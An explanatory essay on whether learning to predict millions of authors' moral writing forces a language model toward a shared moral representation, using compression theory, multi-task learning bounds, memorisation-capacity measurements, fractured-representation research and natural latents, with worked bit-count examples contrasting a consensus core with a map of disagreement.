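# Does learning to predict many moral outlooks force a shared moral model?

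## What is the argument that compression produces a shared moral model?

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by adjusting the parameters (numerical settings) of a large neural network until it predicts a huge body of writing well, including web pages, books, forum threads and news. A model with this training but none as a chat assistant is called a base model. It has to predict text by people who disagree about right and wrong. Some think lying is always wrong, some think it depends, and a few defend things that almost everyone else finds appalling.

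One argument is that learning to predict many people's writing pushes a model towards a common representation of morality. Each writer has a moral outlook, a pattern of verdicts and priorities that shows up in what they write. Because these outlooks have so much in common, storing several million of them separately would take more space than storing the common part once and each outlook as a small departure from it. If that is right, anyone who trains a good enough predictor of human writing also gets something like a shared human morality. That conclusion depends on what the common part contains, which may turn out to be something other than an ethic.

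### Prediction as compression

A base model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, the loss is one bit. At 1/8 it is three bits, and at 1/1000 it is about ten.

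Those bits can be measured in an actual compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to produce one. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share of the symbol that actually occurs, divides that share among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. In the paper's example, the text is AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. It gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, so the interval shrinks to 0.09–0.36. A number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, and anyone with the same model can reverse the procedure to recover it. The more probable the text is under the model, the wider the final interval and the shorter the binary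 number needed to identify it.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, state the relation for a whole source of texts. Write H(D) for the entropy of the source D, which is the shortest average code that any scheme could reach, and KL(D‖M) for the extra cost of using the probabilities of model M in place of the true ones. Then:

average code length ≤ H(D) + KL(D‖M) + 2 bits

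Training cannot change H(D) but lowers KL(D‖M), so better prediction means a shorter code, to within two bits for an entire text. Mazor and his co-authors also prove that, conversely, a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that texts in alphabetical order get codes in the same order. For compressors in general, the conversion can fail if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. This limit doesn't affect the argument about morality, which only needs the step from prediction to compression.

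A more important qualification is that ordinary training doesn't count the model's own size. A compressed file can't be decoded without the model, so strictly speaking the bits for the model's parameters should count too, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out. Delétang and colleagues counted them. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the parameters included at two bytes each, the total was 1,408.9%, or fourteen times the original. A much smaller network, with 3.2 million parameters, reached 17.0% without its own size and 17.7% with it. In ordinary training, developers fix the number of parameters beforehand, and training then lowers the loss on the text alone. The number of parameters limits the model's capacity, but training doesn't penalize the model for each bit it uses below that limit.

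### Two authors and one lie

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose that a nurse tells a dying man that his estranged son has forgiven him, and that this is false. Two authors write about it. One of them puts mercy first and the other puts honesty first. Both pages open with the same facts and arrive at the words "What she did was". The next word might be "kind" or it might be "unforgivable", and nothing in the facts settles which. The author's outlook settles it, and the outlook is nowhere on the page. A predictor can treat it as a latent variable z and sum over the possibilities:

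p(next word | text) = Σ p(z | text) × p(next word | z, text)

Suppose the mercy-first author would write "kind" with probability 0.8, and the honesty-first author with probability 0.1. Without evidence about who is writing, the predictor gives "kind" a probability of 0.45, and the word takes 1.15 bits to encode if it appears. If an earlier paragraph makes the odds nine to one that the mercy-first author is writing, the probability of "kind" rises to 0.73 and encoding it takes only 0.45 bits. The guess about the author will sometimes be wrong, and the text will then take more bits to encode, but over a large body of text, well-calibrated guesses save bits on average.

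*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows in a toy case that a network trained only on prediction can pick up such a variable. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained the network without author labels. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activations at the fifth token of each document, and it identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new documents. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

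Three sharply separated kinds of author are an easy case, since real people are harder to tell apart. But Andreas also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017) on 82 million real Amazon product reviews. Their network trained only on the text, without the star ratings, yet a single unit in it indicated whether a reviewer was favourable with 92% accuracy. An opinion of a product is far from a moral outlook, but it is an attitude that varies between authors, and the network learned to represent it because it helped with prediction.

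### The premises

The argument can now go down in order.

1. Millions of authors with different moral outlooks wrote the training text. (Empirical.)
2. The model has limited capacity, too little to hold a full and separate description of every author's outlook. (Empirical: a fact about engineering.)
3. The outlooks overlap. (Empirical.)
4. So the cheapest model, the one that predicts best within its capacity, stores the overlap once and each outlook as a deviation from it. (Mathematical, given the premises above and a way to measure cost.)
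5. So a trained model contains a common representation of morality. (Empirical: training may or may not find anything like the cheapest model.)

The argument depends on the model having limited capacity, because compression depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. Two models with identical output probabilities have the same loss and the same code length, even if one contains a tidy moral theory and the other is a huge lookup table. Limited capacity rules out the table, so the argument weakens as capacity grows. A model with capacity to spare could keep one morality for sermons and another, largely redundant, for legal opinions without increasing its loss.

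The claim that moral outlooks overlap is vague, because two outlooks can overlap in their vocabulary, in the facts they treat as relevant, or in their verdicts. Premise 4 is sound for whichever of these kinds of overlap exist, though how many bits the sharing saves depends on the number of authors and the size of the overlap.

The argument then has to get from the most compact model to the models that training produces. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, isn't guaranteed to reach the most compact solution, so testing the conclusion requires looking inside real models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that base models already have a separate direction (a line in the network's activation space along which some property varies) for each of the five kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory, a psychological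 theory. These kinds include fairness and loyalty. This is the right sort of evidence, but a direction that separates text about fairness from text about social convention shows that a model has the concept of fairness without showing what, if anything, the model would classify as fair.

### Three things that "shared" can mean

A "shared model" is any structure that a learner stores once and uses to predict many authors. At least three quite different kinds of structure fit that description.

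Authors with different moral outlooks share concepts of what counts as a promise, a betrayal, or consent. One author may think broken promises are trivial and another may think they are grave sins, but both write about promises, and to predict what either will write, a learner has to recognize when somebody has made one.

Another is a consensus core, the verdicts and priorities that nearly all the outlooks in the data share. Almost everyone who writes about torturing a child for fun condemns it. A learner can store that condemnation once and correct for the rare exceptions.

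The remaining candidate is a map of disagreement that records which outlooks exist, how common each one is and how they differ. It doesn't show which outlook is right, and drawing it doesn't require holding any of them, just as an atheist can chart religious denominations by county.

Euthanasia shows how a learner can have the concepts and the map without the core. Suppose a doctor gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has repeatedly asked for it, and suppose, for illustration, that half of the authors who discuss such cases approve and half condemn. To predict either camp, a learner needs to distinguish a free request from a pressured one, and withdrawing treatment from administering poison. Both camps use these distinctions in their arguments, so the learner stores them once. It can also use an author's other views to predict the verdict. An author who has just written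 about the sanctity of life is more likely to condemn the injection, and one who has written about control over one's own body is more likely to approve. These regularities belong to the map. The learner has no common verdict to store, because the authors disagree.

Such a learner, given the words "What the doctor did was" and no clue about the author, would put about half of its probability on approving words and half on condemning ones. This split is a forecast about who is writing, not a lukewarm opinion of euthanasia. If 90% of the authors approved, the probability of approving words would rise to about 0.9, but it would still be a forecast. Andreas argues more generally that when a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about a disputed proposition. He attributes the beliefs to the individual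 authors that it models.

However, concepts and verdicts are not as separate as this suggests. Words like "murder" and "betrayal" both describe and condemn, and philosophers call such concepts thick. An author who calls the injection murder has already judged it. So a defender of the shared model can reply that learning the concepts means learning a good deal of ethics. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) contains a broad version of this reply: because the meaning of words depends on how people use them, a model may be unable to learn what language means without also learning the norms that govern its use.

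I think the reply only goes so far.

The two camps agree that murder is wrong. But wrongness is part of what "murder" means, so this agreement requires no concession from either camp, and they still disagree about whether the injection is murder. Thick concepts like this one add something to the consensus core, but little that would settle a contested case.

### Published versions of the argument

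The best-known relative of the argument is in Wentworth (2020), *Alignment By Default*, a post about whether AI systems might come to share human aims without much special effort. Wentworth first imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of humans. It would predict anything those people did, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Yet in some real neural networks trained for prediction, the concept "tree" corresponds to one neuron or one direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a thing that matters far away from it and discards the rest, such as the position of each cell. The molecular simulation needs no summaries because it carries everything, but real systems lack the capacity for that, so they summarise.

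Wentworth then suggests that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal encoding of human values. His plan is to train a further system on noisy data about what people want, in the hope that it uses that existing encoding. He gives that step a 10–20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%.

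This argument relies on the premise about capacity, but Wentworth's post refers to "human values" throughout and hardly discusses whose they are. In his own analogy, every tree has a branching pattern and no two trees have the same one, so a network with the concept "branching pattern" has a variable that it fills in differently for each tree. By the same reasoning, "human values" could be a latent variable on a map of disagreement, which a model fills in differently for each person. In the comments Wentworth comes close to granting this. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about (such as trees, cars and other humans), are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, since they vary across cultures far more than the category "tree" does. That is a claim about shared concepts, and it leaves open whether there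 is a consensus core. Another commenter doubted that the core would be worth having, and described human values, as people ordinarily use the term, as "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". Wentworth later explained, in *The Ambiguity of Human Values Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), that he uses the phrase "human values" because it is noncommittal, but that doesn't resolve the question of disagreement.

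A contributor to the forum thread *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* comes closer to the numbered premises. They could not imagine a simpler set of concepts than ones like betrayal, autonomy and fairness that would let a model predict the whole internet. This is persuasive for concepts, since two people who disagree about whether a friend's silence was a betrayal both need the notion of betrayal. But even convergence on concepts may be less secure than the comparison with trees implies. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), learners may arrive at the same abstraction because they face similar pressures, much as sharks and dolphins arrived at the same shape, and could diverge if those pressures changed.

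Some researchers who work between neuroscience and machine learning hold a related view, that human values are mostly linguistic concepts. A child absorbs them from the surrounding talk, much as a language model does in training, and reward signals in the brain then make them motivating. On this view, values need not form a coherent system, any more than the concept of a chair does, but they compress well, and a model that learns from the same talk should end up with much the same concepts. This account explains more about disagreement than Wentworth's does, because people who grow up amid different talk should acquire different values. It also explains why opinions with no logical connection come in bundles, because someone who keeps hearing two positions together comes to feel the same way about both. These bundles let a model store a map of disagreement compactly, since a few clues about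 an author predict many of the author's moral judgements. The account leaves open which values, if any, a single model forms from the talk of every culture at once.

The Cosmos Institute essay describes the result of training on human text as a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and of how ideas like help and harm relate. It adds that models do not inherit the best of us: "they inherit all of us". The essay also considers the objection that modelling norms differs from being bound by them, since an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not thereby a saint. It replies that the actor's knowledge is what makes later training work. That may be so, but models that inherit all of us inherit both sides of every quarrel, which fits a map of disagreement better than a consensus core. The AI safety researcher known as davidad goes much further in *Dialogue: Is there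 a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, arguing that recent frontier models have grasped what it is to be good and no longer merely mirror human values.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a later post by Wentworth and a co-author, uses compression to test whether values exist at all. It proposes that one person's values are "a thing" exactly to the extent that the reward signals reaching that person's brain compress well as the output of one consistent valuation. The post calls this an empirical claim, because the signals might not compress that way, and then the sceptic about values would be right. The argument about millions of authors needs the same claim for a crowd. One valuation plus a small correction for each person would have to describe everybody's verdicts more briefly than several unrelated valuations could. The crowd's verdicts might not compress together even if each person's verdicts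 compress well on their own.

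## How much does a learner save by sharing structure between authors?

Learning theory partly explains how much a learner saves by learning to predict many authors' verdicts together and storing their shared structure only once. The saving can be very large, and it grows with the number of authors. However, it doesn't depend on the authors agreeing with one another, and ordinary training may stop well short of the most compact solution.

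### Authors as related tasks

Jonathan Baxter developed the theory in the 1990s. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) considers a learner that has many related tasks, such as recognising Mary's face and recognising Joe's. Each face needs its own rule, but all the rules can use the same features, perhaps the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose. A learner that works on a thousand faces can pool the evidence from all of them to discover good features, instead of relying on a single face.

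Now let each author be a task. The learner has to predict the author's verdict on any situation, and an example is one situation together with that author's verdict on it. The common features describe situations in ways that matter to many authors, such as whether anybody broke a promise or whether the patient consented. What is individual to an author is how much each feature counts, and in which direction. Baxter's result for the number of examples is:

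m = O(a + b/n)

Here n is the number of authors, and m is the number of verdicts the learner needs from each author to predict that author's further verdicts well. The term a measures the size of the individual part and reflects how many verdicts the learner would need from one author if it already had the right features. The term b measures the size of the space of possible features, which for a neural network is roughly the number of adjustable parameters that compute them. The O means the formula holds up to a constant factor.

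Suppose that a is 10 and b is 500. Ignoring the constant, a learner needs 510 verdicts to study one author alone, 60 from each author if it studies ten together, and 10.5 from each if it studies 1,000. The total for n authors is na + b, which includes b only once because every author's verdicts help to determine the same features. Each author's share of b is b/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But a does not shrink, because the learner can't find out what is peculiar to one author from other authors' verdicts.

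This formula is an upper bound, so by itself it doesn't prove that sharing helps. A learner that studied each author separately might need fewer verdicts than its own upper bound. For yes/no tasks, such as judging whether an act is permissible, Baxter gives a lower bound of the same form for networks built from on/off units. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, any algorithm that gets fewer than about a + b/n examples of each task will fail on some set of n tasks. This is a worst-case result, and real authors could be easier to learn.

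Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, also works out the saving in units of information:

R = a′ + b′ (log n)/n, plus terms that shrink faster

R is the average information per author that a learner needs to determine the outlooks of n authors together. The term a′ is the entropy of the true distribution of outlooks, which is the information needed to specify one author's outlook to a learner that already knows that distribution. The term b′ is half the number of dimensions of the space of candidate distributions, measured near the true one.

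The logarithm arises because the learner doesn't know the true distribution of outlooks and has to average over the candidates, which takes extra bits. The excess is another KL divergence. Its total over all n authors grows only like b′ log n, so the average per author shrinks like b′ (log n)/n. Each adjustable number in the shared part adds about half of log n bits to the total. With 1,000 authors that is about five bits, or 0.005 bits per author. With a million authors it is about ten bits, or 0.00001 bits per author. More authors justify storing each number to more decimal places, but the bits this adds grow much more slowly than the number of authors.

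Baxter also analyzes how well the learner predicts the next verdict after seeing m verdicts from each author. The expected excess in that verdict's code length is proportional to (a + b/n)/2m if it learns the authors jointly, and to (a + b)/2m if it learns them separately. With the numbers above and 1,000 authors, the excess is about 49 times as large with separate learning as with joint learning.

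### What the learner has learned

The common part in Baxter's Bayesian model is a prior over tasks, meaning a probability distribution over which tasks are likely to come up, rather than a typical task that real tasks vary. For faces, the prior gives high probability to network settings that pick out one face from others and almost none to settings that compute random junk. Baxter argues that this makes each new face easy to learn. A single photograph of his own face would rule out nearly every other person's classifier, and a few more, smiling, frowning or bearded, would rule out the rest. A learner with an ordinary uninformative prior would typically need thousands of photographs.

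The prior over faces contains no average face. Likewise, a prior over moral outlooks consists of the outlooks that occur and how common each one is, which is almost exactly the definition of a map of disagreement. A learner with that prior can work out a new author's outlook from a few verdicts. The prior would contain a consensus core only if nearly all the probability were on outlooks with the same verdicts.

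The results depend most on the assumption that a small common representation exists. Baxter assumes that the set of candidate priors includes the true one, and he thinks this is plausible for faces because a few measurements do much to distinguish people. He doesn't claim it for every kind of task. Baxter (2020) notes in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* that if an environment has no small feature set, any features the learner finds will be very poor. The gain ranges from nothing to a fall in proportion to 1/n, depending on how the parameters divide between the shared part and the individual parts. The learner also gains nothing if it starts with the true prior, because one author's verdicts then provide no information about another's.

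So the theorem doesn't show that moral outlooks share structure. It shows what a learner saves if they do.

Two further assumptions fit web text badly. Baxter's learner receives each task's examples in a separate batch, while a language model usually gets no reliable label for the author and has to infer from the text what sort of person is writing. The guarantees also apply only to average error over the population. If the average error is 2%, up to 10% of authors could still have an error of 20%. So a learner can satisfy the theorem and still predict a small group with unusual views poorly.

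### A population with two camps

To see where the saving comes from, suppose that 1,000 authors each answer the same 100 yes/no moral questions. On 70 of the questions, every author gives the usual answer with probability 0.95. The other 30 divide the authors into two equal camps with opposite answers, and each author gives their camp's answer with probability 0.9.

A learner with no model of the authors needs one bit for each answer, or 100 bits per author.

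Suppose next that the learner stores one common template, a table of the overall probability of "yes" for each question. On an agreed question, the usual answer takes 0.074 bits to encode and the unusual one takes 4.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits, so the 70 agreed questions take 20.0 bits. The template doesn't help with the contested questions, because half of the authors lean each way. Each answer has an overall probability of 0.5 and still takes a full bit. The total is 50.0 bits per author.

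The learner can reduce the total to 35.1 bits by adding a label for the author's camp. The label takes one bit because the camps are equal in size. With the label, a contested answer takes an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits, so 30 of them take 14.1 bits.

A full count must also include the learner's tables. At 10 bits a number, the template's 100 numbers take 1,000 bits, which is 1.0 bits for each of the 1,000 authors. The version with camps needs a second column for the 30 contested questions, making 130 numbers and 1.3 bits per author. This is a small example of Baxter's b/n. With only ten authors, the tables for the version with camps would take 130 bits per author, and the learner would use fewer bits by writing out all 100 answers. The tables save bits overall from about 20 authors upwards, and with a million authors they would add a negligible amount per author.

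Now change the population so that only 10 questions have a usual answer and 90 are contested, with the same probabilities as before.

| What the learner uses | 70 agreed, 30 contested | 10 agreed, 90 contested |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| One common template | 50.0 | 92.9 |
| Template and camp label | 35.1 | 46.1 |
| Template and camp label, with the cost of the tables | 36.4 | 48.0 |

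In the divided population, the authors rarely agree and the common template saves almost nothing, but the full model still removes more than half of the bits. The agreed questions account for about 77% of the full model's saving in the original population but only 13% in the divided one, where the rest comes from how the authors disagree.

If a population has no contested questions, and everybody gives the usual answer to each of the 100 with probability 0.9, encoding the answers takes 46.9 bits per author. If it has no agreed questions, and two equal camps favour opposite answers to all 100, with each author giving their camp's answer with probability 0.9, it takes 47.9 bits. Complete consensus and complete polarisation differ only by the one bit needed to identify an author's camp, so the size of a compression gain can't show how much consensus there is.

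The gain depends on how strongly authors' answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose that each of the 90 contested questions still splits the authors in half, but independently of the others, so that an author's answer to one is no guide to the rest. A camp label then no longer helps, and the best available code takes 92.9 bits. The camps save so many bits because a few answers predict all the others. One contested answer moves the odds on the author's camp from even to nine to one, and a second answer on the same side moves them to 81 to one. Real opinions lie somewhere between perfectly correlated and independent, and survey data can show where.

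A defender of the common morality could fairly object that the example treats questions as bare labels. Real camps argue about the same considerations, and a learner that grasped them could predict verdicts on questions it had never seen, which makes the shared part more valuable than a table of answers. But the camps can share those concepts and still disagree about every verdict, as with euthanasia.

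### How short of space real networks are

The argument depends on networks having too little room to store authors one by one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this room in *How much do language models memorize?* by training networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any reduction in the number of bits needed to encode them must come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the number of bits a network stored rose until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

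The networks stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, since gradient descent may not find the best way to pack information in.

The Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. Llama 2's result on Wikipedia works out at roughly three bits per token, if a token is about four characters. On that rough figure, the training text contains about 1,500 times as many bits as the model could memorise, even after good compression.

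Other measurements give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per parameter from experiments with synthetic facts, and another that a model would need around 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter, which it treats as a lower bound, for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data method on small networks and finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3 would have one bit for about every 2,300 training tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly five and all come from small networks or small add-ons, but even a larger error would leave Llama 3 far too small to store its training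 text.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text, and these memorised individual passages until the information in the data exceeded their capacity. Memorisation then fell, and the networks began to do better on new text. One theory, they write, is that a model which can't memorise each passage "is forced to share information between datapoints". The argument about moral outlooks is a specific case of this reasoning, and the general pattern appeared in actual training.

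A common test uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether that passage was in the training data. From their experiments, the researchers predict that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the test will do no better than chance on an average passage. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. If an average passage leaves no detectable trace, the model probably doesn't store an average author's private outlook separately either. Authors whose words appear thousands of times in the data, such as a famous philosopher or the writers of scripture, may be an exception.

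So the capacity premise holds for the training data as a whole, but morality is a less simple case. Suppose the first toy population has ten million authors. The shared tables take 1,300 bits to store and save about 650 million bits, or around 500,000 for each bit stored. Memorising one author's answer to one question saves at most about one bit for each bit stored. A network with limited space should therefore learn the shared tables long before it memorises individual authors' peculiarities.

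A second copy of the table saves nothing, but it also takes up very little capacity. A realistic description of how moral outlooks vary would need far more than 130 numbers. Suppose it needs a million numbers of 10 bits each, and a network keeps ten copies, one for sermons, one for legal opinions, one for advice columns, and so on. The copies would take up about 0.35% of Llama 3's memorisation capacity. Baxter's formula also implies that duplication adds little per author when there are many authors. If the learner stores the shared part ten times, that part adds 10b/n per author instead of b/n, which still goes to zero as the number of authors, n, grows.

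Limited capacity therefore puts strong pressure on a network not to store each author separately, but only weak pressure on it to have exactly one moral model. The weak pressure exists because duplicates take up space that could hold something useful, so a learner that used its capacity perfectly would remove them. Whether gradient descent does so is an empirical question.

### The fractured representation objection

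Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that it often doesn't. They hypothesize that networks trained in the usual way tend to have a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each of which operates in a different context. "Entangled" means that abilities that ought to be independent interfere with one another. They compare this to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different versions of the same function in many places. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each concept once and keeps it separate from the rest.

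Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. These networks are unusually easy to study because one picture shows everything a network does. Researchers can also draw a picture for each unit in the network, showing how the unit responds at every position.

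One of these pictures was a roughly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it fresh random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The copy produced the same picture in a different way. In the original network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and carried through to the end, and some units corresponded to parts such as the eyes or the mouth. The trained copy had no such symmetry until its final layer. Varying single weights in the original changed the skull in sensible ways, such as making its mouth taller or making it wink, while doing the same in the copy only distorted the picture.

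If language models are like this, the last step of the argument about moral outlooks fails. A model might keep separate moral mechanisms for sermons and for contracts even when its capacity was limited. Each mechanism might help predict thousands of authors, but the model would contain no single common morality.

There are hints of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got it right whatever the objects were. The newer model may have unified its arithmetic, or it may have covered more cases with separate mechanisms, and Kumar and colleagues accept that correct answers can't show which happened.

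They suggest that the order of learning is part of the cause. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first, then a face-like shape, then the skull, so later features could build on earlier ones. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic works well. The same could happen with morality, since training mixes children's stories about sharing with court rulings on fraud, and nothing ensures that the model learns the simple cases first.

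The objection has limits, some of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They present their case as a position to debate and don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent must be fractured. Their clearest evidence comes from very small networks, each trained on one picture. Those networks don't face the pressure behind the argument about authors, where millions of people use the same concepts and the network has no room to learn them afresh for each person. Kumar and colleagues consider a similar pressure when they ask what would happen if a network had to draw trillions of skulls. They say it might at some point learn that skulls are symmetrical and switch to a unified solution, or more examples might only bring more fracture and a lower loss.

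Grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones, is evidence that ordinary training can find unified solutions. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do on a clock. The network learned the training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the rest. In between, regular patterns gradually emerged inside it. The run used weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

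The researchers then trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. With both this penalty and weight decay, the median run generalised in about one twelfth of the steps. Without weight decay, the penalty could cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100.

These results help both sides. A network found a regular solution with no special pressure towards one except weight decay. But it needed tens of thousands of steps after it had fitted the training data, and directly rewarding compressible activations made a large difference, which suggests that ordinary training rewards them only weakly. Unlike modular division, which is a closed problem with an exact answer, the verdicts of millions of authors follow no exact rule, and a network that has captured most of the pattern in several separate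 pieces may gain very little by merging them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that most current training methods are likely to produce fractured solutions, because unified ones are rare among the possible solutions to a problem.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) identifies fracture by how a representation responds to intervention, which suggests an experiment for moral outlooks. A researcher could alter the part of a model that represents promises in advice columns, then check whether its predictions about promises in sermons and legal opinions also change. If they do, the model has one representation of promising for all three kinds of writing. If only the predictions for advice columns change, it has several.

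## Is the shared part a common core or a description of the population?

If the experiment on promises found that a model has one representation of promising for every kind of writing, that would show that the model shares structure between authors. It would not show whether that structure is a consensus core or a map of disagreement. As the two-camp example showed, counting bits doesn't settle this either.

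A theorem by Wentworth and David Lorell gives a different test, identifying the latent variables that one learner can be sure of finding in another learner with the same predictions. The map of disagreement passes this test if each observation is a large sample of authors. If each observation is a single author, only a core can pass, and only where nearly everyone agrees.

### When two learners must share a latent variable

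In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about some observations but may use different latent variables to do so. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

The answer depends on two conditions, one of which is mediation. A latent variable *mediates* between observations if they are independent of one another given its value. For example, if we don't know a die's bias, many sixes in the first hundred rolls give us reason to think a six is more likely on the next. Once we know the bias, earlier rolls don't help us predict later ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls.

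A latent variable is *redundant* if you can work it out from any single observation. In the paper's example, the observations are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, and the variable is the bicycle's colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk big enough to measure reveals the temperature, because it is the same throughout the gas. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in two well-separated chunks are independent.

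The die is less straightforward. One roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant across single rolls. But 500 rolls reveal it fairly well, and so do the next 500. So for the same die, the bias is approximately a natural latent if each observation is a batch of 500 rolls, but not if each is a single roll.

The main theorem is that if one variable mediates between some observations and another is redundant across them, the first determines the second. The mediator carries everything the observations share, including any redundant variable. So a natural latent is a function of every other mediator, and if Alice has one, she can work out its value from whatever mediator Bob uses.

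Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The first observation is trivially a mediator, since anyone who already knows it learns nothing more about it from the second. The same is true of the second observation. Bob could therefore use either whole observation as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

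### The population of authors as a latent variable

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss moral outlooks, and the application to authors that follows is not theirs.

A learner treats authors as exchangeable if its probability for a set of texts doesn't depend on the order in which the authors appear. De Finetti's theorem shows that, if this holds for an endless sequence of authors, the learner must predict as if each author were an independent draw from a fixed but unknown distribution. For moral writing, that distribution is the map of disagreement, together with what people of each outlook tend to write. One author's text therefore helps predict another's only by giving information about the map.

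A learner can't infer the map from one author. Suppose it knows that there are two camps on euthanasia and treats every possible split between them as equally likely. After reading one author who approves, it should raise its estimate of the approving share from 1/2 to 2/3, but the share is still very uncertain. Reading half a million randomly chosen authors would let it estimate the share to within about 0.07 percentage points. Learning the map from authors is like learning a die's bias from its rolls.

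Suppose we divide a million authors at random into two halves and train a different learner on each. Given the map, the halves are independent, and either half is enough to work out the map, so it is approximately a natural latent over them. The two learners should therefore arrive at nearly the same map. If the authors split evenly over euthanasia, both maps will show an even split. The maps will contain a consensus core only where the authors agree.

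Wentworth and Lorell's one worked example with numbers shows how the core and the map are related. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees one batch is left with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the median of the other, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. If the flips are authors, the bias is the split in the population and the median is the majority verdict. The split determines the majority verdict but can't be recovered from it, because 51% and 99% give the same majority. Likewise, a learner can read the verdicts on which nearly everybody agrees off the map, but can't reconstruct the rest of the map from the core alone.

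The conclusion that two learners will share a map is weakest for rare outlooks. If one author in 500,000 holds some unusual view, each half contains one such author on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. The learners' maps will therefore agree about common outlooks and differ about rare ones.

Real authors are also not quite exchangeable, because they quote and answer each other and because it matters when they wrote. A learner can easily account for dates by treating authors from the same period as exchangeable and keeping a separate distribution for each period, which gives a more detailed map. The theorem can also fail for a short sequence. For example, a debating handbook that always prints one essay for a motion and one against is exchangeable, since either essay may come first, but no distribution makes the two essays independent. This failure matters little if the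 authors in the training data are a sample from a much larger population of people who might have written.

Two learners with different training data will also make slightly different predictions, but the theorem assumes identical ones. The post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a small difference can lead to very different natural latents. In its example, one learner is almost certain that a million-bit string is a copy of another string, and a second is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, and about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to make either learner switch. The first learner's natural latent is the million-bit string, and the second's is empty.

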